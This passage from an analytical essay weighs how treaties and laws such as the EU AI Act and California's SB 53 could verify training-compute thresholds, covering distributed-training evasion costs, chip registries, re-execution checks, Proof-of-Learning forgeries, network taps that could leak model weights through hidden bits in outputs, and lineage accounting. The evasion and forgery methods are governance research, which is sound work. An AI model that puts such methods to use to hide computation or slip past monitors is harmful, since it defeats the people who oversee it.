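C_local = C_raw × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_local is the equivalent amount of computing in a single central cluster. C_quality also accounts for the wrong choice of model size. Each factor is a number between 0 and 1.

The drift between merges determines η_H, which falls with the logarithm of the number of local steps. The loss is only 2–10% in the runs that Rahman models. Compressing updates (η_comp) loses about 1%, a value Rahman took from Covenant-72B. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data (η_rep). Two copies may each have found a good solution, while the average of their weights is worse than either. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is higher for large models than for small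 ones. The last factor, η_act, applies only if the model is too big for one site. Several sites then each hold some of its layers and exchange compressed intermediate results over the internet.

The quality factor, χ, comes from limited memory. For any amount of training compute, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of data, called the Chinchilla optimum after a 2022 DeepMind model. Small sites can't hold a big model, so the operator has to train a smaller one on far more data than is ideal, and each extra token improves it less.

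Rahman's cheapest ways of passing the three thresholds come out as follows. The operations are Rahman's C_local divided by η.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Operations the chips perform | Central compute for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

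At the lowest threshold, the operator needs only about 1.3 times the compute of a central run that gives an equally good model. This rises to about four times at 10^25 and about twelve times at 10^26. Nearly all of the extra compute is needed because the model learns less from the same amount of computation, even though the chips stay busy. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the hardware bill by more than 120, but improves the model only as much as roughly tripling the compute of a central run. Rahman thinks the quality penalty is too harsh where the excess of data is modest, because developers often deliberately train small models for longer to make inference cheaper. At the top end, though, the model gets about 50 times the ideal amount of data.

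Rahman estimates that getting the equivalent of 10^25 centrally performed FLOP from small sites costs about three times as much as using a central cluster. A rich developer might pay that to escape a ban, but probably not to escape a reporting duty.

### How much of this has anyone measured?

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. The simulator applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, which came out after Rahman had first built the simulator, did better than several of the simulator's assumptions and provides a partial check. The $1.6 million estimate is for a run with about twice the compute of Covenant-72B, the $31 million estimate for one with 20 times, and the $3.8 billion estimate for one with 200 times. Epoch AI's simpler projection, that 10,000 sites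 would need about six times the compute of a central run, draws on the same experiments, so it isn't independent support.

The figures for the largest runs could be wrong in either direction. If splitting a model's layers across sites does more harm than Rahman's best guess, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by about half. Nobody has checked the Chinchilla formula at this scale. Rahman also concedes that the analysis favors the evader in places, such as by assuming unlimited fresh training text when the biggest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. On the other hand, it covers only pretraining, the long first phase on general text. Later phases, such as reinforcement learning, need less communication and are easier to spread across sites.

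The prices also depend heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that the run can last two years. Rahman gets this figure by assuming that a treaty has slowed AI progress, so that a model is still worth having after a long run. At today's pace, by the same reasoning, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake it. To finish in that time, an operator would need at least five times as many chips, spread over more sites, which would lower efficiency.

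The second problem is the size limit on sites, which exists only in MIRI's draft. The $31 million and $3.8 billion figures combine it with legal thresholds already in force. An operator avoiding the European or Californian rules today could use much larger sites, and Rahman finds that costs at the top then rise far less steeply. The $1.6 million figure has neither problem, because the threshold, the size limit and the slower world all belong to the same treaty. It is also the closest of the three to the evidence, which makes it the most worrying.

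### What the verifier can do about small sites

MIRI has already amended its draft treaty in response. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) admits that the old definition of a cluster left a loophole. The treaty already banned secret networks of small sites, but an operator could deny that any one site was part of such a network. The amended draft requires a site to register if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips). The old rule counted only speed, so a site using older chips with a lot of memory for their speed could stay under the limit and still hold a large model.

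With the memory limit, the operator must either train a smaller model for far too long or divide the model among sites. MIRI's post says that this "nearly doubles" the cost of evasion, while Rahman's paper, published a month later, estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Even a doubling wouldn't deter an operator ready to spend $31 million. The limit is more useful for forcing the operator to use about five times as many sites, which means more leases, deliveries and technicians. It places little burden on everyone else, because ordinary workstations and single AI servers stay well below it. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose control of advanced AI, also considers a memory limit and suggests lowering the permitted cluster size if the limit isn't enough, though that would require more intrusive tracking.

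Chip tracking exploits the inefficiency, since an operator that wastes most of its compute needs more chips, and a registry leaves fewer of them unaccounted for. Rahman rates a registry that also verifies where chips are as highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states. But its effectiveness depends heavily on the threshold. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. At $30,000 a chip, $31 million buys about 1,000 H100s if the operator spends nothing on servers. A registry that accounted for 99.99% of the world's stock would still leave more than that unaccounted for. The $3.8 billion needed for 10^26 buys up to 127,000 chips, or 0.8% of the stock, and a good registry should reveal a gap that large. Many existing chips will also never be able to report their location, and Decoupled DiLoCo can combine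 old and new chips in one run.

Forensic accounting, the tracing of purchases through financial records, is also better at detecting large purchases than small ones. Rahman expects investigators to spot private companies that secretly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware, but a $1.6 million purchase is ordinary for a hospital or an engineering firm.

An operator with many sites runs a greater risk of being reported by its staff than one with a single secure building, because each site needs people to install and repair the machines. Rahman proposes rewarding whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10–30% of the resulting penalty. This needs no new hardware and could start immediately. Rahman expects it to work well against companies but poorly against states, because an outside program can hardly reach or protect a state's staff.

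Once one site is discovered, a short-notice inspection there can provide evidence about the others. A treaty that took effect in 2011 allowed the United States and Russia 18 such inspections each per year at the other's nuclear facilities. But an inspector who finds a small cluster still has to show that it belongs to a larger run, and newer training methods let a run continue when some sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites together. Rahman does not recommend bandwidth caps or monitoring by internet providers, because a capable operator could evade them too easily.

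Nobody has measured a detection rate for any of these countermeasures, so Rahman's ratings are informed guesses. Most of the countermeasures depend on the operation being big, with many chips to track, a lot of money to trace and many employees who might talk. Ansari cites a more pessimistic critic, Mueller, who argues that governing AI compute would require total control over distributed computing and is unrealistic at best. That seems too pessimistic for runs of 10^26 FLOP, because a purchase worth billions of dollars is hard to hide. It is harder to dismiss for runs of 10^24 FLOP, because the hardware costs less than many houses in San Francisco and the work needs few sites and few people.

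## Can the operator declare work that the chips did not do?

An operator that splits a run can keep every declaration true, but an operator can also lie about what its chips did. It can declare training as inference, so that a forbidden run appears in the records as a chatbot service. It can give a false account of how it trained a model, perhaps leaving out half of the training. It can understate how fast its chips worked, for example by reporting that an 80-hour job took 100 hours, and use the other 20 hours for something else. It can also add undeclared items to a batch of declared work.

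A power meter can't show whether the chips did the declared work, so the verifier has to test the declaration another way. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which examines how well power readings can limit hidden work, has to assume that the declared work ran.

### Commit first, check later

The usual test starts with a hash, a short string computed from a file of any size (256 bits in the common SHA-256 version). Changing one character of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. So an operator that hands over the hash of a record has committed to that record without revealing it.

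The operator commits to all its records in this way before it knows which ones the verifier will check. The verifier then draws a random sample, and the operator has to produce the original file for each hash in it. A trusted machine hashes each file to confirm that it matches, then re-executes the work. For inference, it runs the declared model on the declared prompt and compares the output with the declared answer. Models choose among likely words partly by chance, so the record also has to include the random numbers used. For training, the machine trains from one checkpoint on the declared data for some number of steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

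The operator must submit its records before it learns which ones will be checked, because otherwise it would need honest records only for that sample. The sample can also be small. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

Inference records are hard to invent, since the operator can't know what a large model will answer without running it. To pass off training as inference, the operator has to run real inference for the records, which takes up chips it wanted for training. It could run that inference on chips the verifier doesn't know about, but then those chips couldn't be used for training.

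### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

Training records have proved easier to fake. Jia and colleagues introduced Proof-of-Learning, the best-known early scheme for checking them, in 2021. They wanted to settle ownership disputes by making it impractical for someone who had stolen a model to pose as its trainer. The real trainer would keep a series of checkpoints and the data and settings used between them, and a verifier would repeat the training between some of those checkpoints. Repeated runs didn't match exactly, so the verifier accepted any result close enough to the recorded checkpoint. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that a forger would need at least as much computation as the honest trainer.

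They were wrong. In 2022 another group produced forged records that passed the check and took less computation than training. In 2023 several of the original designers published forgeries that took even less computation and worked against more versions of the check. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without understanding deep learning better. The failure matters for compute thresholds as well as for ownership, because an operator that wants to understate a model's training must forge a similar record, with a shorter history that ends in the same weights.

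Newer designs still repeat stretches of the run but leave a forger less freedom. The operator must commit to the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, and the repeated run must match exactly, not approximately. Even so, Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data built to fool a partial re-execution as an unsolved research problem.

Another possible replacement is zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation produced a certain result, without revealing the private data that went into it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue for using them on the largest training runs.

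### Accounting for the chip-hours

Re-execution can confirm that the declared work is genuine. Compute accounting then has to show that this work used nearly all of the cluster's chip-hours. The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the first section has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 700,000 of them, or about 3%.

The operator can overstate how long real jobs took, because chips never run at peak speed and the operator decides how well to tune its software. If it declares that 85 days' worth of work took the full 90, the missing five days amount to 1.2 million chip-hours, more than enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. To notice, the verifier has to know to within a few percent how fast each job should run. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an open problem too. They conclude that devices outside the chips probably suit rules under which a small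 share of undeclared computing is tolerable. Narrower margins might require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every AI chip.

Even loose accounting slows the operator down a lot. If 5% of the cluster's capacity is unexplained, a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 58 days, one of 10^25 takes about 19 months, and one of 10^26 takes 16 years. If the verifier can reduce the unexplained share to 1%, even the smallest of these runs takes nearly ten months. Delay is the only penalty, since the model learns as much from each token as it would in an open run.

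Operators may also declare work that has nothing to do with AI. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether such claims are plausible, for example by questioning a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

### Evidence that the operator doesn't write

The operator writes all the records described so far, and a hash only prevents it from changing them later. Network taps provide a second record that the operator doesn't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data center. Oxford University's AI governance initiative published the design in April.

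A proposed gateway device sits on the cables between the data center and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, evens out the timing, and hashes the contents. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the operator keeps the contents. When the verifier later picks a hash, the operator has to produce the matching traffic, and a separate facility reruns the model to check whether it would have sent exactly that traffic. Simple glass splitters in the fiber-optic cable give both sides a copy of the device's output, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

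Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage cost for a data center with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. The operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. That figure excludes servers, electricity and backups, but it also assumes that every token is sent in its own bulky wrapper. Simple compression would greatly reduce the total, so storage still looks affordable.

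It is less certain that the gateway works, because at publication it existed only as a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/8,000 of what the data center in the estimate would send. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and the team expects a few engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that the organizations Ulyssean and Amodo have already prototyped physical network taps.

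A device at the outer boundary is supposed to make hidden training pointless by keeping the results inside the building, though it can't detect the training itself. But Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token of ordinary model output by exploiting small differences that the verifier has to tolerate. A data center with 200,000 chips produces so many tokens that it could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip does inference at full speed and the operator controls all the outputs. At a hundredth of that rate, the leak would still take less than eight months. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages going in.

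### Cankaya's low-trust system

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* builds the taps into a larger system meant for rival states. Naci Cankaya of MIRI published it as a draft and asked experts to find the mistakes. Here the taps sit further inside the data center, and each covers perhaps a few hundred chips. Along with the hashes, the operator provides a manifest listing which pieces of traffic belong to which jobs. The verifier doesn't have to believe the manifest, because later checks test it.

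Those checks take place in an isolated room in the operator's own data center, so that no secrets have to leave the site. The room contains at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same files and repeat the same work, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. Each can hand the heavy arithmetic to a fast AI chip that nobody trusts, as long as it doesn't give that chip the declared answer, which a corrupted chip could copy instead of doing the computation.

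The verifier can also test the chips' memory by filling it with random data and asking for random pieces back within a time limit, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a whole group of chips takes tens of minutes, and wiping the group's built-in drives takes hours.

Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it. Many questions remain open, including how to install and power the taps securely and whether the incoming traffic accounts for everything that comes out. Declared training is a particular problem because a training run may spread over the whole cluster. Taps around small groups of chips work for inference, where little data has to cross between groups. For training, the verifier would need either one boundary around everything or taps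 on the much faster internal cables, and engineers are still testing whether those are practical. The version that could be ready soonest would therefore be better at confirming inference than training.

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible substitute for the isolated room. In the fastest experiment Cankaya cites, one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip can run that pass in about half a second. But the verifier needs proofs for only a sample of requests, and 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. The experiment covered inference on a small model, however, and the proofs use whole-number arithmetic that doesn't exactly reproduce what the chips did.

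The verifier also can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the operator lied, the checking software has a bug, or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. Cankaya warns that if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will collapse under false alarms. But if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, it has less to fear from cheating. The two sides would have to measure the normal error rate and agree on how to investigate mismatches beforehand.

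### Do rounding errors leave room to hide work?

How often innocent mismatches occur depends on whether one computer can exactly repeat another's AI work. Many engineers have assumed that it can't. AI chips keep only a few digits of each number, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. An answer from a large model involves billions of additions, and their order can change with the type of chip, the software, and the number of requests the chip handles together.

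If the verifier has to accept small differences as noise, the operator can hide information in them. The 0.1 bits per token come from a statistical check that tolerates some noise. Such checks can limit how much an operator hides but can't reduce it to zero.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent noise is repeatable. The experiments ran models from Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers on several types of Nvidia chip, using two popular, unmodified programs for running language models. Repeated runs matched in every bit as long as the chip type, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the number of requests in the batch stayed the same. Separate chips of the same type gave identical results, even in different companies' data centers.

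The only exceptions were a few routines for compressed models that use "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order is unpredictable, but other routines can do the same job without atomic additions.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For one part of a small model, the program and a real chip produced the same values for all 71 million intermediate numbers. A verifier could therefore check the operator's results without owning or trusting the same chips. The operator would only have to log its setup and the number of requests batched together in each pass through the model.

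If this holds up in practice, re-execution of inference becomes a pass-or-fail test, and rounding errors become useful evidence, because an operator that secretly adds requests to a batch will often change the rounding of the declared ones. With long prompts, however, Cankaya found that the size of the batch often made no difference to the result, so extra requests would leave no trace. Some developers also use software whose results never depend on the batch, which makes work easier to repeat but also helps hide extra requests. An early version slowed inference by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its V4 model. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding does depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

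Estimates differ on how much computing the verifier would need to repeat a sample of requests. Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could repeat 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate the order of the additions. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work, and thought it practical only on a very small scale. The estimates differ partly because Cankaya's program imitates only the rounding and not the whole chip. But the difference may not matter much for such a small sample. Even at 10,000 times the original computing, repeating 3,200 requests a day would take about 1,100 H100s, or roughly 1% of a data center with 100,000 chips.

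There is much less evidence for training. Cankaya tested only inference, and notes that backpropagation and the exchange of gradients can both introduce atomic additions. Repeatable versions of these operations exist, and Cankaya says that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an ordinary processor to repeat the exact matrix multiplications that an Nvidia chip performed, whether for training or inference. Matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in training, but an exact check also has to reproduce everything between them, including the order in which thousands of chips combined their gradients.

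The verifier also needs an accurate profile of every software version in use, because in one of Cankaya's tests a major update to Nvidia's software changed a model's intermediate values by 1–5%. For inference on Nvidia chips, rounding no longer seems a strong excuse for a mismatch if the operator keeps proper logs, but it could still be an excuse for a large training run.

### Limiting the size of each piece of work

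The verifier may not need to know exactly what each job was. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether a workload is compartmentalized, meaning that it divides into small pieces, each of which a computer can reproduce from a fixed model and a small amount of input and computation. The paper argues that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training can't have it. Answers to chatbot users qualify because one user's answer doesn't depend on another's. Training doesn't qualify because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The verifier can limit the input and computation for each piece without learning the operator's secrets.

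One of the paper's authors has claimed that any large training run would exceed these limits at least a millionfold. Suppose the limits allow a piece of work with a million tokens of input, about 2 megabytes. A run on a trillion tokens, declared as a single piece, would have a million times the allowed data. It would also need about three million times the allowed computation, because training takes three times as much computation per token as inference.

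The operator could instead declare each training step as a separate piece. Every piece would need the latest weights and the optimizer's running averages as input, since the fixed model contains neither. At about ten bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need about 10 terabytes of input for each piece, five million times the limit. So the claim is right for a run of this size.

The margin is narrower for smaller runs. By the same calculation, the full training state of Covenant-72B, the model trained over ordinary internet connections, would be about 360,000 times the limit. The compressed updates that its sites sent each other, at 2 gigabytes, would be only 1,000 times the limit. Further training of an existing model on a billion tokens would also exceed the data limit by a factor of 1,000. Services that process video might need a higher limit, which would narrow all these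 margins.

Even a millionfold excess isn't a detection rate, and it helps the verifier only if the taps capture all the traffic and the operator can't keep updated weights in memory from one piece of work to the next. The possibility of keeping weights in memory is one reason for Cankaya's memory tests.

Some training would also pass verification because most of its computing really is inference. As *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, a developer could generate and score the answers for reinforcement learning on monitored chips, perhaps 95% of the computing, and secretly use the remaining 5% to update the weights. Its declarations about the monitored chips could then be completely accurate.

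## How can the compute behind one model be added up across separate jobs?

After confirming every declared job, a verifier must still work out which jobs contributed to the same model. Seferis and Fist's proposed method for cloud companies avoids this question by adding up all of a customer's large jobs, related or not. A record of which checkpoints each job started from and produced would let the verifier add up only the jobs that contributed to the same model.

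### The lineage graph

For every training job, the operator would record the FLOP used and the hashes of the starting and final checkpoints. The verifier can then match the final hash of one job to the starting hash of the next without seeing any weights. The records form a graph in which each checkpoint is a point and each job is an arrow from an older checkpoint to a newer one.

In this invented example, an operator runs six jobs, each well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

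| Job | Starts from | Produces | Compute used by the job | Compute behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New random weights | A | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | A | B | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | B | C | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| 4 | C | D | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| 5 | A | E | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | B and E, merged | F | Almost none | 9.5 |

Model D crosses the threshold because Jobs 1 to 4, which form a single line of descent, add up to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, although the largest of them used less than half the permitted amount. Job 5 doesn't count toward D because it branched off at A. All six jobs add up to 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, but no single model took that much compute to train.

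In general, the compute behind a model m is

C(m) = Σ c_j

where c_j is the compute used by job j. The sum includes every job from which the arrows lead to m, and it counts each job once.

An operator could try to hide that one job continues another by slightly altering the checkpoint between them, which would change its hash. The verifier therefore needs a rule that every job starts either from a checkpoint that an earlier job produced or from new random weights. A starting checkpoint with no recorded origin then violates the rule. Small jobs need records too because, as Shavit points out, a verifier who finds a piece of a model in a chip's memory can't tell from the weights alone whether they come from a long run or a short one.

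The total also depends on an accurate figure for each job. Peigné and colleagues propose that the operator commit to a maximum FLOP count before training starts. The cryptographic proofs for the run would include a running total of FLOP, updated at each step, that must stay below this maximum. To understate its compute, the operator would have to use a bigger model, more steps or more data than it declared. A bigger model's weights wouldn't fit the declared dimensions, and extra steps would add exchanges between servers, which a network tap can count.

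To detect undeclared data, the verifier picks training steps at random and asks for proof that the text used in them came from the declared dataset. If the operator used ten times the declared data, nine out of ten checks would fail, so two checks would catch it 99% of the time. The verifier would need about 49 checks for the same chance of catching an operator that used only 10% more data than declared.

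Nobody has built this system. Peigné and colleagues estimate that it would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years to build. The first version would cover only the pretraining of models that use all their weights on every token. It would leave out reinforcement learning, runs across several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. It also depends on a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has yet produced.

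### Merged, branched and distilled models

The verifier should count each job only once. In the table, job 6 produces model F by combining the weights of B and E, which takes almost no computation. Adding the totals for B and E gives 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but this counts job 1 twice. The correct total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover several of these cases. As a general principle, providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the compute that produced the original weights counts. The guidelines have no separate rule for a shared ancestor, but counting job 1 twice would add computation that never took place.

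By training several branches from one base model, an operator can use a lot of compute without any single model crossing the threshold. Suppose the operator trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and makes ten specialized versions, each with another 0.9 × 10^24. Each version totals 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although the operator has used 1.8 × 10^25 in all. A rule about individual models allows this. But if the operator later merges the ten versions, all 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP count toward the merged model, so the verifier has to keep the records of branches that seem to have been abandoned.

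In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The compute is harder to count because no weights pass from teacher to student. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate the student's training data, unless that data is public. If the teacher generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

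The amount left out can be large. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, generates 1 trillion tokens to train a student model with 20 billion weights. Training the teacher took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on it takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's official total includes only these last two amounts, so it is 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a nineteenth of the compute used to train the teacher.

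The teacher's training still counts toward the teacher's own total, so an operator can't use distillation to hide one large run. But it could train several teachers, each just below the threshold, and have one student learn from all of them. The student would learn only what the teachers' outputs convey, and it is uncertain how much of their combined ability it would acquire. Because public data is exempt, an operator could also publish the teacher's outputs and leave the compute used to produce them out of the count, although its competitors could then use them too. A lineage record could also name the models that generated each job's training data, which would let the verifier calculate a second total that includes the teachers.

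The Commission also excludes compute used for safety tests, for training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and for experiments that only taught the researchers something. An operator might label part of a real run as an experiment, but the lineage graph would expose this if a later job started from the experiment's checkpoint.

### Fresh starts that aren't fresh

An operator can also hide a model's earlier training by declaring that a job began with random weights when it began with a trained model. Shavit describes a version in which the operator reports one long run as many short ones, and passes off the final weights of each as the random initialization of the next. This has almost no effect on throughput or learning, because the training itself doesn't change.

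Shavit's remedy would require the operator to generate its random starting weights with a known program from a short number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same weights, so the operator would hand over the seed, and the verifier would generate the weights again and compare. A 256-bit seed allows at most 2^256 different starting points, a vanishingly small share of the possible settings of a model with billions of weights, so the operator has no realistic chance of finding a seed that produces a trained model. In Proof-of-Learning, the older scheme described in the previous section, the verifier used a weaker test, checking only whether the starting weights appeared random.

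Peigné and colleagues propose a "genesis proof" for the start of a training run. The operator commits to its starting weights, the verifier chooses training examples at random, and the operator proves that it ran one full training step on them. This ties the declared weights to computation on actual chips, but weights that had already been trained could also pass. A proof of where the weights came from is still unfinished, partly because it requires exact public definitions of how a developer generates, rounds and stores its random numbers.

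Seeds don't work for models that are older than the rule or that the operator downloaded, so the verifier needs an estimate of the compute already used to train them. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so an operator that started from it could add roughly 6.7 × 10^24 before reaching the EU's threshold. If the operator started from a model that someone else had trained in secret, the verifier would have no public figure to use.

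### How Europe and California count

Under the European rules, the Commission treats a model as the same model after later training if the original provider does that training or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. This applies whether or not the model is already on the market. All the jobs leading to model D would therefore count toward its total compute.

If an unrelated company modifies the model, it normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the compute it uses for the modification is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original ...". For DeepSeek-V3, this threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is in the EU's highest-risk class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says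 that companies modifying a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The one-third rule spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it seems to let companies split training between them without the later ones becoming the provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25. The second company doesn't normally become the provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute. If each later company may treat the version it received as the original, eight companies in a row could increase the total almost tenfold, since (4/3)^8 is about 10, without any of them adding more than a third.

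The Commission has ways to close this gap. The one-third test is only an indicator, companies acting for the original provider don't count as unrelated, and the Commission can put a model in the highest-risk class on its own initiative. But it would first have to discover the chain, and that would require lineage records from every company involved.

Providers may choose their own method of estimating compute if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, so a verifier should look more closely at any model with a declared total above about 7.7 × 10^24. Using lower-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the total, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

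California's SB 53 also counts compute cumulatively. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the 10^26 threshold covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the same interpretation. Neither describes a rule like the one-third test, so it is less clear what California expects of a company that makes a small change to another developer's very large model.

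The European Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission says it will revise the guidelines as technology and the market change, but in May 2026 its guidelines page listed no version later than July 2025.

### Tests for hidden descent

If the records are missing or false, the verifier can look for signs of shared ancestry in the models themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. The units within a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so if two models started separately, the seventh unit in one has no special connection with the seventh unit in the other. The test measures how closely the two models match, then shuffles the units of one and measures again. If the original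 order matches far better than the shuffled ones, the models probably share an ancestor.

The method correctly identified every related pair among 21 public models, which form 210 pairs, and it still worked after long fine-tuning. It also gives the exact probability that unrelated models would match so well by chance, so the verifier can choose its false-alarm rate. The rate matters when there are many models to compare, because a thousand checkpoints form about 500,000 pairs, and a 1% rate would produce about 5,000 false links.

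An evader can defeat this version by reordering the units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that pairs up units according to how they respond to the same text. It does this twice, using different parts of the layer, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The second test still worked after the units were reordered, and even after individual layers were retrained from scratch. Its false-alarm rate isn't mathematically guaranteed, but it behaved as it should in the experiments. An evader could still distill the old model into a new one with fresh weights, but training the new model would take compute.

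Sometimes the verifier can't see a model's weights and can only send it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this case, which checks whether two models continue a text in the same way more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the models derived from another, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. A larger share of its flags would be wrong in a group where derived models were rarer. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and their developers had mostly made ordinary modifications rather than trying to hide where the models came from. A distilled student could also resemble its teacher closely enough to be flagged, even though the EU's rules don't count the teacher's training toward the student's compute.

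Both kinds of test need two models to compare. They can help when an operator declares one long run as ten unrelated models, because the verifier can compare the ten with each other. They don't help if the operator has kept the ancestor secret and declared only one descendant. Even when they find a link, they don't show how much compute was used to train the ancestor.

The verifier can check a single model by examining its training history. A language model with random weights gives every possible next token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its average cross-entropy loss is about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. A trained model's loss is far lower, so an operator that started from trained weights would have to invent convincing early checkpoints to hide this.

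*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to detect such inventions. The operator commits to a random seed in advance and later provides its training data and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then tests the checkpoints on this data, because a model does unusually well, for a while, on text it has just seen. If the history is true, this advantage should appear in the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on a text and fade in later ones. If the operator invented part of the history or left out some of the data, the checkpoints should not fit this pattern.

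In experiments, these checks caught all the forgeries known from research on Proof-of-Learning. But the models were far smaller than today's largest, and new forgeries may defeat these checks as earlier ones defeated Proof-of-Learning. Shavit notes that an operator hiding a forbidden run has advantages over a model thief, because it knows the run's true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost.

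Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as international nuclear inspectors do, so that the operator can't design a forgery to pass them. Commitments made before the run starts would also make it very hard to invent a history that ends in the right weights. But they are difficult to arrange for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run.

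## Can training be timed to fall between checks?

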